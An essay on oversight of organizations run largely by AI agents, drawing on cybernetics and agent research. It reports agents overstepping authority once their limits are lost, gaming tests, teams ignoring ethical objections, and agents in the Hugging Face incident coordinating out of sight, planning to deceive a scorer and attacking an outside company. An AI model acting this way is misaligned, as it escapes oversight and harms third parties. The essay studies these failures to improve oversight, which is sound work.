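# Designing oversight structures for organizations where AI agents do much of the work

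## What oversight has to do when agents run a firm's operations

Oversight in a firm means checking whether operations are going as the firm wants and correcting them when they are not. Managers, accountants and auditors have long done this. In 2025 and 2026 firms began to hand some operations to AI agents, so oversight arrangements developed for human staff now have to cover software that can run in many copies at once and act without waiting for anyone.

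A firm's ability to notice when its agents go off course and correct them depends on how much its overseers can see and do compared with how much the agents do. Organizational cybernetics, a branch of management theory dating from the 1950s, studies this relationship. Accounting practice and AI safety research offer practical methods for parts of the problem.

### From one request to many agents

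An AI agent is an AI model that plans and carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as email, databases or payment systems. When a customer disputes a card charge, a clerk can ask a chatbot to draft a reply, but the clerk checks the facts and sends the letter. An agent with the right access opens the customer's record, compares it with the merchant's evidence, issues the refund and writes to the customer. The model picks a step, calls a tool, and uses the result to pick the next step, repeating this in a loop.

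*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) analyses an agent as a model, a harness (the surrounding software that supplies instructions, memory, tools and credentials), an environment it acts on, and a person or institution that delegates authority to it. These parts vary independently. A firm can give a weak model wide credentials or a strong model none, so the damage an agent can do depends on its permissions as well as its intelligence.

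The chain of delegation then gets longer. A person who used to hand over one task now starts several agents at once, and some of those agents start others, usually called subagents, to handle pieces of the job. The person at the top may see only the final result. Open technical standards now let agents from different makers pass tasks to each other, but Zhu and Cai point out that this compatibility doesn't make the delegation trustworthy. An agent can receive a correctly formatted request that nobody in the firm would have approved.

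### How far delegation has gone

The most detailed figures come from AI companies' own research departments. In November 2026 OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also depended on the kind of work. The rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the improvement could come from a better choice of tasks.

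The amount of agent work has grown too. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), citing the same November report, puts agent runtime at 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. A researcher who spent eight hours only watching agents would have about ten minutes for each hour of their activity. Runtime is a poor measure of useful work, but it is a better measure of how much there is to oversee, because useless activity can also do harm and someone has to look at it.

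OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. Each intervention was also an inspection, because somebody looked at unfinished work and changed its direction. When agents finish more tasks unaided, the firm loses these unplanned inspections and has to replace them with planned ones.

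Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. As The Rundown AI explains, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Other firms are some way behind. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. In the 28 days they examined, up to June 2026, 17.3% of the people using OpenAI's products through a business account had used Codex. Among Codex users more widely, over 10% ran three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. The researchers, most of whom work for OpenAI, describe their own company as unrepresentative because its staff know the models well and can use them at little cost. For most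 industries, a firm that runs most of its operations through agents is therefore still an extrapolation. The evidence comes mainly from software and research, where work is often easier to check than in, say, insurance claims.

### Control, and the loop that maintains it

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that inaction would not achieve anyway, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, such as "customers who are owed a refund get one within two days". This definition starts from what the people in charge want, whereas writers on AI risk often understand control as the ability to constrain the AI or shut it down.

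By this definition, a firm that can switch off every agent it runs is still not in control if the wrong customers keep getting refunds. A firm can also be in control without directing each step. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company that sets routes, schedules and bonuses but leaves the driving to its drivers. The company needs the drivers' goals to fit its own well enough that the parcels arrive.

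A manager directs AI agents mostly by setting the conditions around them, such as permissions, instructions and spending limits. Some theorists doubt that anyone controls a social system. Watson and Brezovec, whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, argue that an outsider can only disturb such a system and then work with its response. The reply, which is persuasive for a firm with agents, is that the methods these critics prefer, such as observing how a system behaves and shaping the conditions around it, come very close to control in the sense of setting and achieving goals.

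Achieving goals reliably requires a loop with three functions, which Chin and colleagues call sensing, decision-making and intervention. If agents handle disputed card charges, sensing means finding out what they have done, through transaction logs, customer complaints or a reviewer's reading of sample cases. Decision-making means comparing that information with what should have happened and choosing a response. Intervention means carrying out the response, which might be to reverse a payment, rewrite an instruction or withdraw a permission. The firm then has to sense again to learn whether the change worked. Textbooks on management control describe nearly the same cycle and add the communication lines between its parts. These lines matter because the loop is incomplete if a reviewer who spots a problem can't reach whoever can change the agent's instructions.

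The loop has to deal with both single errors and drift, a growing gap between what a firm's agents do and what the firm wants. Drift can occur even when no single action breaks a rule. Suppose agents may refund up to $50 without approval and are instructed to settle disputes quickly. Refunding is faster than investigating, so over some months the agents come to refund doubtful claims they would once have investigated. Each refund is below $50, so the log contains no violations. The gap can also grow when a new kind of fraud changes what the firm wants and the agents carry on as before.

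To detect drift, somebody has to compare behaviour over time with a standard, and that standard may not be written down. Chin and colleagues observe that many real goals are vague, or that people can only infer them from how an organization behaves. Many firms could not say what share of doubtful claims they want to refund. They had experienced staff who knew roughly when to be generous, and the agents' instructions may not include that knowledge.

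### Regulators and variety

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organizations. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948, and the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby developed much of its theory of regulation in the 1950s. In Ashby's account, disturbances threaten to push certain important quantities out of bounds, and a regulator is anything that senses the disturbances and acts to keep those quantities within bounds. In a thermostat system, the important quantity is the room's temperature and the disturbances are mostly weather. In a firm run by agents, the regulator is the whole oversight arrangement, including both people and software. The disturbances include fraudsters, changing markets and the agents' own mistakes, so adding agents gives the regulator more to handle.

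Ashby measured the difficulty of the task by variety, the number of different states or behaviours something can show, often expressed in bits as a base-2 logarithm. A reviewer who can only approve or refuse a payment has a variety of two, or one bit. If the reviewer can also hold the payment or question the customer, the variety is four, or two bits. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator can keep outcomes steady only if it has enough different responses for the disturbances it meets. Speed also matters. Chin and colleagues note that a heating system will fail if it is too weak for a blizzard or if it measures the temperature only once a year.

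They also distinguish the variety a system has in principle from the variety it actually exercises, and only the variety it exercises keeps anything under control. A reviewer may have the authority to stop an agent, but if using it means a night of angry merchants and an awkward meeting, and nobody has ever done it, the firm should not count on that response.

A firm can close a gap between overseers and what they oversee in two ways. Attenuation reduces the variety that reaches an overseer, as when a firm lets agents pay only merchants on an approved list. Amplification increases the variety an overseer can respond with, for instance by giving a reviewer software that can pause forty agents at once. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, built his account of organizations around balancing variety in these ways. His viable system model describes five functions, from operations up to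 policy, that an organization needs to survive in a changing environment.

Accountants arrived at some of the same ideas in a different way. They use "internal control" to mean the rules, limits and checks that a firm builds into its processes to meet its aims and make its reports reliable. In an audit, someone independent of the work tests evidence and reports to those in charge. AI safety researchers have contributed the AI monitor, a model that reads the records of other agents and flags suspicious behaviour.

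### A payments company with 200 agents

An invented company that moves money between shoppers and merchants illustrates these ideas with numbers. Its 200 AI agents do most of the daily work. They settle disputes, issue refunds, pay merchants and freeze accounts that look fraudulent. Together they take 20,000 consequential actions a day (100 each), meaning actions that move money or change what a customer can do. Of these, 0.1%, or 20 a day, are wrong, such as a payment to the wrong account or a freeze on an honest merchant.

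The company has ten human reviewers. Each can examine 60 cases a day, at eight minutes a case, so the team sees 600 actions, or 3% of the total. Suppose they choose cases at random and recognise every error they see, which is a generous assumption. On average they will find 0.6 errors a day, or three of the hundred errors the agents make in a five-day week. On slightly more than half of days they will find none. The company would need 334 reviewers to examine every action, well over one for each agent.

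A sensible firm would not rely on random selection alone, and the largest users of agents do not. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers the company's oversight of its own agents. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, one system checks agents' actions before they are carried out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion agent decisions that Anthropic analysed for August. A second system reads records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review roughly the 50 with the highest priority. This filtering leaves human reviewers with about one flagged transcript in 2,000, so the value of their review depends almost entirely on whether the software ranks the right 50 at the top.

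The payments company's sample is also slow to reveal problems. If the agents drift until their error rate doubles to 0.2%, the reviewers will find an average of six errors a week instead of three, but even at the old rate they would find six or more by chance in about one week in twelve. After four weeks the expected total is 24 errors instead of 12, and a careful manager would probably act. By then the agents will have made 400 more wrong actions than they would have at the old rate. The $50 refunds would take even longer to detect, because a reviewer who checks each one against the rules would find no error.

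## How agents' work drifts, singly and in groups

The payments company's agents came to approve doubtful refunds because refunding took less time than investigating. Work can also drift when an agent loses an instruction halfway through a long task, behaves differently after a change to its model or prompt, or uses a permission that somebody forgot to withdraw. Agents in groups also pass mistakes to one another and occasionally organise themselves in ways nobody planned.

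*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes distinguishing goal drift from acceptable adaptation as an open problem, with several proposed measures but no standard one. If the payments agents start holding back more refunds during a wave of fraud, for example, they may be doing what the firm would want, or they may have become needlessly strict. The transaction log would look much the same either way. Experimenters avoid this problem by giving an agent a goal so clear that they can count any departure from it.

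### Goals that shift during a long task

In an early experiment, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They gave each agent a goal in its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any other text), either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Stocks that served one goal worked against the other. Each step represented a quarter of trading. The agent then received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of more successful competitors, which put pressure on it to pursue the opposite goal without ever instructing it to change.

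The researchers scored drift against an undisturbed run. An agent that put 80% of its budget into the right stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure scored 0.2. With a prompt that only stated the profit goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. A more emphatic prompt, which told the agent to ignore everything except its goal, reduced drift in every model.

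Those models are now old, and their successors resist this kind of pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran newer models through 30 steps of the same simulation, and all of them showed little or no drift. But the researchers also had the newer models take over a run in which an older one, GPT-4o mini, had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, generally going further than before. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to the original goal. Most models recovered well in a second setting, where they sorted patients in an emergency room queue, so the effect depends heavily on the task. Still, a firm that replaces a poor agent with a better one may pass on the drift if it also passes on the old agent's files.

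Some of the models in these handovers put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. Arike and colleagues call this drift through inaction. It is easy to miss because every new decision looks correct, and the harm comes from holdings the models left in place.

Pressure can also come from the material an agent works on. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row and one rule to follow throughout. In one version, the rule favoured speed over security by telling the agent to rely on a stored login check instead of repeating the check before sensitive operations. Comments in the code gave reasons for repeating it. GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule at first, so a check on the first task would have found nothing wrong, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule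 in all ten runs. It drifted far less when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. The models seem to move towards values that their training reinforced. GPT-5 mini was still overriding its instructions, even though many managers would be glad to see an agent insist on security.

Other failures are more abrupt. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes simulations in which agents ran a vending-machine business for very long periods. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. This kind of collapse is at least visible in the business's revenue.

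### Rules that drop out of memory

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a long task fills the window, the harness has a model summarise the work so far, and the agent continues from that summary, a process called compaction. The agent can still look up what it has built in its files, but it loses any instruction given only in conversation unless the summary repeats it.

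Summaries of an agent's earlier work often omit rules it was given. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, although the summarising prompt asked for constraints to be kept. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers also examined 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

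In the program-building test, agents started cheating before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why they began. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of whether losing rules causes agents to break them. In 1,800 simulated runs, five models did 16 kinds of office and technical work, always with a permitted way to finish the job. The researchers varied the time pressure, whether the agent's summary left out the limits on its authority, and whether the software would let it take a forbidden action. When the limits were missing and the forbidden action was possible, agents overstepped in 55% of runs. In a comparison of summaries alone, they overstepped in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the limits and in none when it kept them. The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so these figures measure the harm a lost rule can do. Salle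 and colleagues' results are the better guide to how often rules get lost.

Compaction increases violations of a firm's own rules the most. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models and found that violations rose from 0% to 30% after compaction. The rise was 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders, but only 6 points for actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as deleting a live database. The payments company's $50 limit is one of the more vulnerable rules because a model's training gives it no reason to treat $50 as important.

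An agent can also keep its goal but apply it to the wrong thing. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) calls this "binding drift", as distinct from "commitment drift", in which the goal has dropped out of the agent's context. A payments agent with commitment drift stops checking the merchant's evidence, while one with binding drift checks the evidence carefully but for a different dispute. Repeating the instruction would fix commitment drift but do little for binding drift.

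### Changes of model or prompt

When a firm changes the model or the instructions behind its agents, behaviour that overseers rely on may change too, or may fail to change when it should. Menon and colleagues let agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although a version of the same Claude model that reasons before answering usually switched. A manager who edits an agent's instructions in the middle of a job therefore needs to check that the edit has had an effect.

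An agent's supporting components can also affect whether it follows rules. In Chen's tests, GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of cases when it worked from summaries it had written itself, and in 53% when a DeepSeek model wrote them. Someone who checked only which model the agent ran on would have missed this change. The difference is large, though there were only 15 cases of each kind.

### Permissions that pile up

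Agents accumulate permissions for the same reason human staff do. Granting access solves an immediate problem, and leaving it in place causes no trouble that anyone notices. Suppose the payments company gives its dispute agents access to merchants' bank details for a weekend so they can correct a batch of failed payouts. On Monday the agents go back to disputes but keep the access. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a proposal for governing agents in large firms, mentions this "permission creep" alongside unregistered agents and unmonitored chains of delegation.

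The agents' behaviour has not changed at this point, so a monitor that reads their actions has nothing to flag. The danger arises when spare permissions combine with other kinds of drift. In the main experiment by Ying and colleagues, no agent overstepped in any condition where the software offered no forbidden action, even when the limits were missing from its summary. Spare permissions remove that protection, so an agent that forgets it must not alter bank details could then alter them.

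### Teams that behave worse than their members

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Anthropic, tested whether several well-behaved agents would keep each other honest, as a firm might hope. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, they gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. They use "AI Organization" for a team whose members have different roles, communicate, and work towards a common goal.

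Ten of the twelve jobs went to a simulated consultancy, whose managers, specialists and interns emailed each other and produced a proposal for a client. The researchers based each request on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised. In one, a bank wanted higher profits from consumer lending and pointed out that poorer households and some minority communities were its most profitable borrowers. This request was based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which had paid $335 million to settle allegations of lending discrimination. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single agent a list of the team's roles and asked it to simulate the team's discussion before writing.

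The other two jobs went to a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among coding agents that approved each other's changes. One job was to recommend the news articles that would get the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to get more views than true ones. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

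The researchers gave every result two scores between 0 and 1, one for business success and one for ethics. In the consultancy, an AI model graded the proposals' business success with a rubric from business case competitions, and their ethics with a rubric that measured how well they followed the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. For the software jobs, the researchers ran the finished programs on new data. They measured business success by article views or cost per patient, and ethics by the share of false articles recommended or sepsis cases missed.

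With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents in all three settings. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in two of them. The table gives the team's average score minus the single agent's.

| Setting | Score | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Business | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Consultancy | Ethics | −0.483 | −0.045 |
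| News recommendation | Business | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| News recommendation | Ethics | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | Business | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| Sepsis treatment | Ethics | −0.154 | −0.007 |

In the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better than its predecessor, but single agents and teams improved by the same amount, so the gap between them did not change. A firm that tests a new model only as a single agent could easily misjudge how much its teams had improved.

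Results for the other models were mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores whether it worked alone or in a team, so there was little room for a gap. GPT-5 mini got better business results alone, because its teams often failed to send or format their emails properly. The researchers also graded the GPT models against OpenAI's own published specification and found differences in only some scenarios.

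Refusals explain part of the gap, because single agents refused more often and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score. With Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the team on the original seven-point scale, and still scored 2.27 points higher after the researchers removed all refusals. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, gave the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. These raters were crowdworkers, so their ratings reflect ordinary rather than expert moral judgement.

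The transcripts suggest how the gap arises. A manager agent splits up the job, and the agent doing each subtask doesn't see what the manager left out of it. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those making financial projections or searching the web did not. Agents who received the concerns often ignored them and then stopped emailing the agents who had raised them. In the lending case, an agent working alone refused to target vulnerable borrowers and offered a financial health programme instead. A team recommended finding customers by postcode in areas with household incomes below $45,000, and responded to its members' objections by adding a plan to document the bank's business justification. Peer approval among the coding agents didn't help much, since reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve.

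The researchers sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with various hierarchies and lines of communication, and found that structure had only a small effect on either score.

The study used jobs in which profit and ethics conflict, so the gap does not measure how often a firm's teams will misbehave in ordinary work. It covers two kinds of business and five models, all released before 2026, and the two GPT models did not show the general pattern. It does show that agents that behave well alone may not do so as a team, which is reason enough to test the team.

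### How one error becomes ten

Agents in a team also act on each other's mistakes. Telukunta and colleagues describe this with a number, k, the average number of further errors that each error causes. One original error leads to k more, those lead to k², and so on. The total, counting the original, is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k), for k below 1.

Once k reaches 1, the total has no bound, and in practice errors keep spreading until somebody stops them or no unaffected agents remain. Telukunta and colleagues therefore propose that firms keep k below 1 even under the heaviest load. A margin is worth having because the total climbs steeply near the limit. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total from 2 to 2.5, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total from 5 to 10. If the payments company's 20 wrong actions a day were all original errors, spread at k = 0.9 would turn them into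 200.

The damage would be more uneven than the average suggests. If the number of further errors each error causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, then at k = 0.9 about 41% of errors would cause no others, while just under 2% would start chains of 100 or more. A reviewer who traced a few errors would probably conclude that they don't spread. Telukunta and colleagues therefore recommend recording the size of each chain, since a growing number of long chains is an early warning even when the average looks healthy.

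Errors spread between agents through messages and shared memory. A message reaches the agents it is addressed to, while an entry in a shared database or notes file reaches every agent that consults it, including agents that start work weeks later, until someone corrects it. Telukunta and colleagues give an example assembled from several real types of failure. An agent in an IT department mistakes a harmless login for a stolen password and records its conclusion in a store that other agents read. Those agents lock accounts and quarantine computers. Human staff then receive thousands of separate tickets, each plausible by itself, and every agent appears to be working normally. In the handovers in Menon and colleagues' experiment, capable models took a faulty record as a guide to what they should do next, which is direct evidence for one link in this chain.

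### Limiting the spread

To keep k low, a firm first has to know where its agents can influence each other. Telukunta and colleagues propose a register in which every workflow declares the memory, tools and message channels it shares with others, and a deployment system that blocks any workflow with an undeclared connection. For shared memory, they add expiry dates, restrictions on who may write, and labels showing which agent wrote each entry. If the payments company later finds that one agent misread a fraud report, staff can use the labels to find everything else that agent wrote. A register can still miss channels, because people can declare only those they have thought of.

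Isolation limits the damage an error can do, whatever the value of k. If the company divides its 200 agents into ten groups of 20 with no shared memory or messages between groups, an error can reach at most 20 agents. The number of pairs that could affect each other falls from 19,900 to 1,900. But isolation also stops useful information from passing between groups. A group that recognises a new type of fraud can't warn the other nine unless the company builds a channel for warnings, and that channel can also carry mistakes.

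Using different base models helps with a separate problem. Agents that run on the same model are likely to misread the same case in the same way, so errors that look independent occur together. Models do differ in how they fail. In Chen's experiment, violation rates after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. But models from different makers may work together less smoothly. In a test of reproducing research papers, Salle and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries for other agents. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before, while GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43. Overseers also have to learn each model's habits. It makes sense to mix models where a shared mistake would be very damaging, but probably not everywhere.

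### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents found an unintended channel. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI to prepare it.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. Each was supposed to work alone, but the agents all installed software from the same internal store, and some noticed traces of the others there. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. On July 8 one of them used the store to set up a message board and ask for help. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By July 13 about 1,200 had taken part, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files.

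Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. This was a reasonable inference from the published description of the test, but METR understands that OpenAI had never put the check in place. The agents repeated the mistake to each other and to newcomers, and spent the following days on large joint projects to get past the check they expected by deception. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, that grew out of one of these projects. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

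The group developed its own management. The agent that founded the board passed its findings to a second agent with a larger budget, which sent hundreds of assignments to others. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator, often through intermediaries. The agents adopted conventions such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other. Beer's viable system model includes a function for this kind of coordination, though he expected the organization to provide it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

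The agents' goal of passing the test did not change. METR found that some agents recognised the attack as outside their assignment and joined anyway, so reminding them of the assignment's limits would not have stopped them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

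The case was unusual in several ways. The agents were taking a hacking test with many impossible tasks, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Redwood investigator Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigation also had limits. It focused on July 7 to 13, although agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and the investigators had to rely heavily on AI models to read the transcripts. Commenters on the forum LessWrong objected that OpenAI had set the investigation's scope and could redact its findings.

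The shared software store is the part of the story most likely to recur in an ordinary firm. Its purpose was to deliver software, so a register of communication channels might have left it out. One of the LessWrong commenters also said that coordination may not be obvious from any single agent's transcript. A reviewer reading one transcript at a time could see an agent installing software and reading files, but would have to compare many transcripts to discover that the agents were working together.

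## How much control capacity a firm needs

Reviewers who sample a few cases or read one transcript at a time let many problems through. Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a lower limit on how much trouble any such arrangement lets through. The law follows from counting outcomes in a table of disturbances and responses, so it applies to both people and software, but it rests on an assumption that popular accounts usually leave out.

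### Ashby's table

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) presents regulation as a game between two players. The disturbance, D, moves first and picks a row of a table. The regulator, R, sees that move and picks a column. The outcome is the cell where the row and column meet. In Ashby's first example, each player has three moves.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
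| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always get outcome a by answering D's move 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If R could only play α, D's move alone would determine whether the outcome was b, a or c.

No outcome appears twice in the same column of this table, so for a fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The law assumes this. In any such table with r rows and c columns, R has to choose one response for each row, so R must use at least one column for r/c rows or more. Those rows all give different outcomes because the column contains no repeats. There will therefore be at least r/c different outcomes, whatever responses R chooses.

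Suppose the payments company's agents can go wrong in 64 ways, and its reviewers have eight responses, such as reversing a payment, questioning the customer or pausing an agent. If the assumption holds, the reviewers cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below 64/8 = 8. In bits, the disturbances have a variety of 6 and the responses a variety of 3, so the outcomes have a variety of at least 3. Sixteen responses would lower the minimum to four outcomes, and 64 would lower it to one. More than 64 would gain nothing. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (Cody, Shadab and colleagues, 2022) makes this limit explicit by giving the minimum outcome variety as the disturbance variety minus the regulator's variety, or zero if that is negative.

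A regulator may not reach the minimum set by the law. In another of Ashby's tables, R has four responses to five disturbances and can always get outcome a, but it can never get c because no cell contains it. Similarly, having eight possible responses to a wrong payment is little use to a firm if none of them recovers the money.

That table also breaks the law's assumption. One response gives outcome a against four of the five disturbances, so R needs only two of its four responses to get a every time. Ashby allows for such cases with an extra term. If the same outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum falls to r/(kc), or in bits:

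outcome variety ≥ disturbance variety − response variety − log₂ k

With k = 8, the payments company's minimum drops from eight outcomes to one, so its eight responses could be enough. The extra term matters a great deal in a firm because one response can handle several kinds of problem. Reversing a payment fixes a wrong account, a wrong amount or a duplicate, and a spending limit caps the loss whatever the agent was trying to do.

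A controller does not always need as much variety as the thing it controls, according to *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online Principia Cybernetica reference entry by Heylighen and Joslyn. People often state the law more strongly, as requiring at least that much variety, but Heylighen and Joslyn write that this version ignores the extra term and "does not hold in general". Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet still finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

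Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, goes further and calls the law a limited tautology. On this view, people who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good ways to design a controller. Ashby would have accepted part of this, since he wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment". A tautology can still be informative, and *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an online notebook on his work, describes the law as a very simple theorem with profound consequences. Studying a firm can't refute the theorem, but it can show that one response handles many disturbances, which makes the limit looser than the popular version implies.

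### What the overseers' responses have to carry

Counting gives a rare fault the same weight as a common one, whereas entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced into communication theory, accounts for how likely each fault is. The entropy H(D) is the average uncertainty about the disturbance, in bits, and H(D|R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the response. Their difference is the mutual information, I(D;R), which measures how much the response reveals about the disturbance.

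Writing E for the outcome, the law's assumption becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R): for a known response, outcomes are at least as uncertain as disturbances. Knowing the response cannot, on average, make the outcome more uncertain, so H(E) ≥ H(E|R). Together these give

H(E) ≥ H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R)

Mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either variable, so H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R) also holds, which is the form Ashby gave. The mutual-information version is stricter. A reviewer who chose among eight responses by rolling an eight-sided die would have 3 bits of response variety, but the responses would be unrelated to the disturbance and so would not regulate it.

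The two versions give very different results for the payments company. Each of its 20,000 daily actions can be treated as right or wrong, and a reviewer can approve or refuse it. Approving a right action or refusing a wrong one gives a good outcome, and the other two combinations give a bad one, so the law's assumption holds exactly. At an error rate of 0.1%, the uncertainty is about 0.0114 bits per action, or 228 bits a day. The ten reviewers give 600 verdicts a day, which could carry up to 600 bits, more than enough by that count. But the reviewers choose cases at random and cover only 3% of the actions, so their verdicts carry about 7 of the 228 bits, and at least 221 bits of uncertainty pass through to the outcomes.

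A firm can turn this into a test. Let T be the most outcome entropy it will accept, and let K be the entropy version of Ashby's extra term, the variety that disappears without any change of response. The overseers' responses must then satisfy

I(D;R) ≥ H(D) − K − T

The payments company doesn't meet this condition. Cutting the errors that get through from 20 a day to 10 would mean a T of about 124 bits, and K is zero here. The responses would have to carry at least 104 bits a day about which actions are wrong, but they carry 7. The reviewers need better information about where to look, and giving them more ways to respond wouldn't help.

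Low entropy means only that outcomes are consistent, so the firm also has to check that they are the outcomes it wants. If the agents refused every refund, for example, the outcomes would have zero entropy.

Information has to travel both ways between overseers and agents. In an exercise by Ashby, a general faces ten army divisions, each with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers can bring in 576,000 bits a day, under 6% of the total. Even with perfect intelligence, the general can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day. A firm has the same problem if its reviewers spot every bad refund but wait a week for an engineer to change the agents' instructions.

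The source of an overseer's information also matters. Some overseers learn about faults only from their results, for instance through customer complaints. Ashby shows that such a regulator can never be perfect, because the better it suppresses errors, the less it learns about them. At best, it lets small errors happen and learns enough from them to prevent large ones. Even this would fail for the doubtful $50 refunds, since customers rarely complain about receiving money they were not owed.

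### An inequality for fleets of agents

Telukunta and colleagues apply the law to agents in their CASE framework, published in August 2026. They first require that

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

where H(A) is the entropy of the agent behaviour that needs regulating and H(O) is the variety of the oversight system. The right-hand side is the mutual information between the agents and their overseers. It also equals H(O) − H(O|A), which can never be larger than H(O), so every firm meets the requirement. Consider overseers who approve everything. Their variety is zero and their approvals reveal nothing about the agents, so the inequality reads 0 ≥ 0 and holds. The formula leaves out the outcomes, and without them it can't tell working oversight from a rubber stamp.

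Their second inequality is the one they want firms to use:

human variety × G ≥ agent variety

G is the gain from tools such as automated triage, summaries, tiered escalation and AI-assisted supervision. Telukunta and colleagues want a firm to compute the peak variety of the agents under each human team, and to block deployment if the left side of the inequality falls short. Unlike the first inequality, this one can fail. Its main virtue is making a firm treat oversight as a capacity that can run out.

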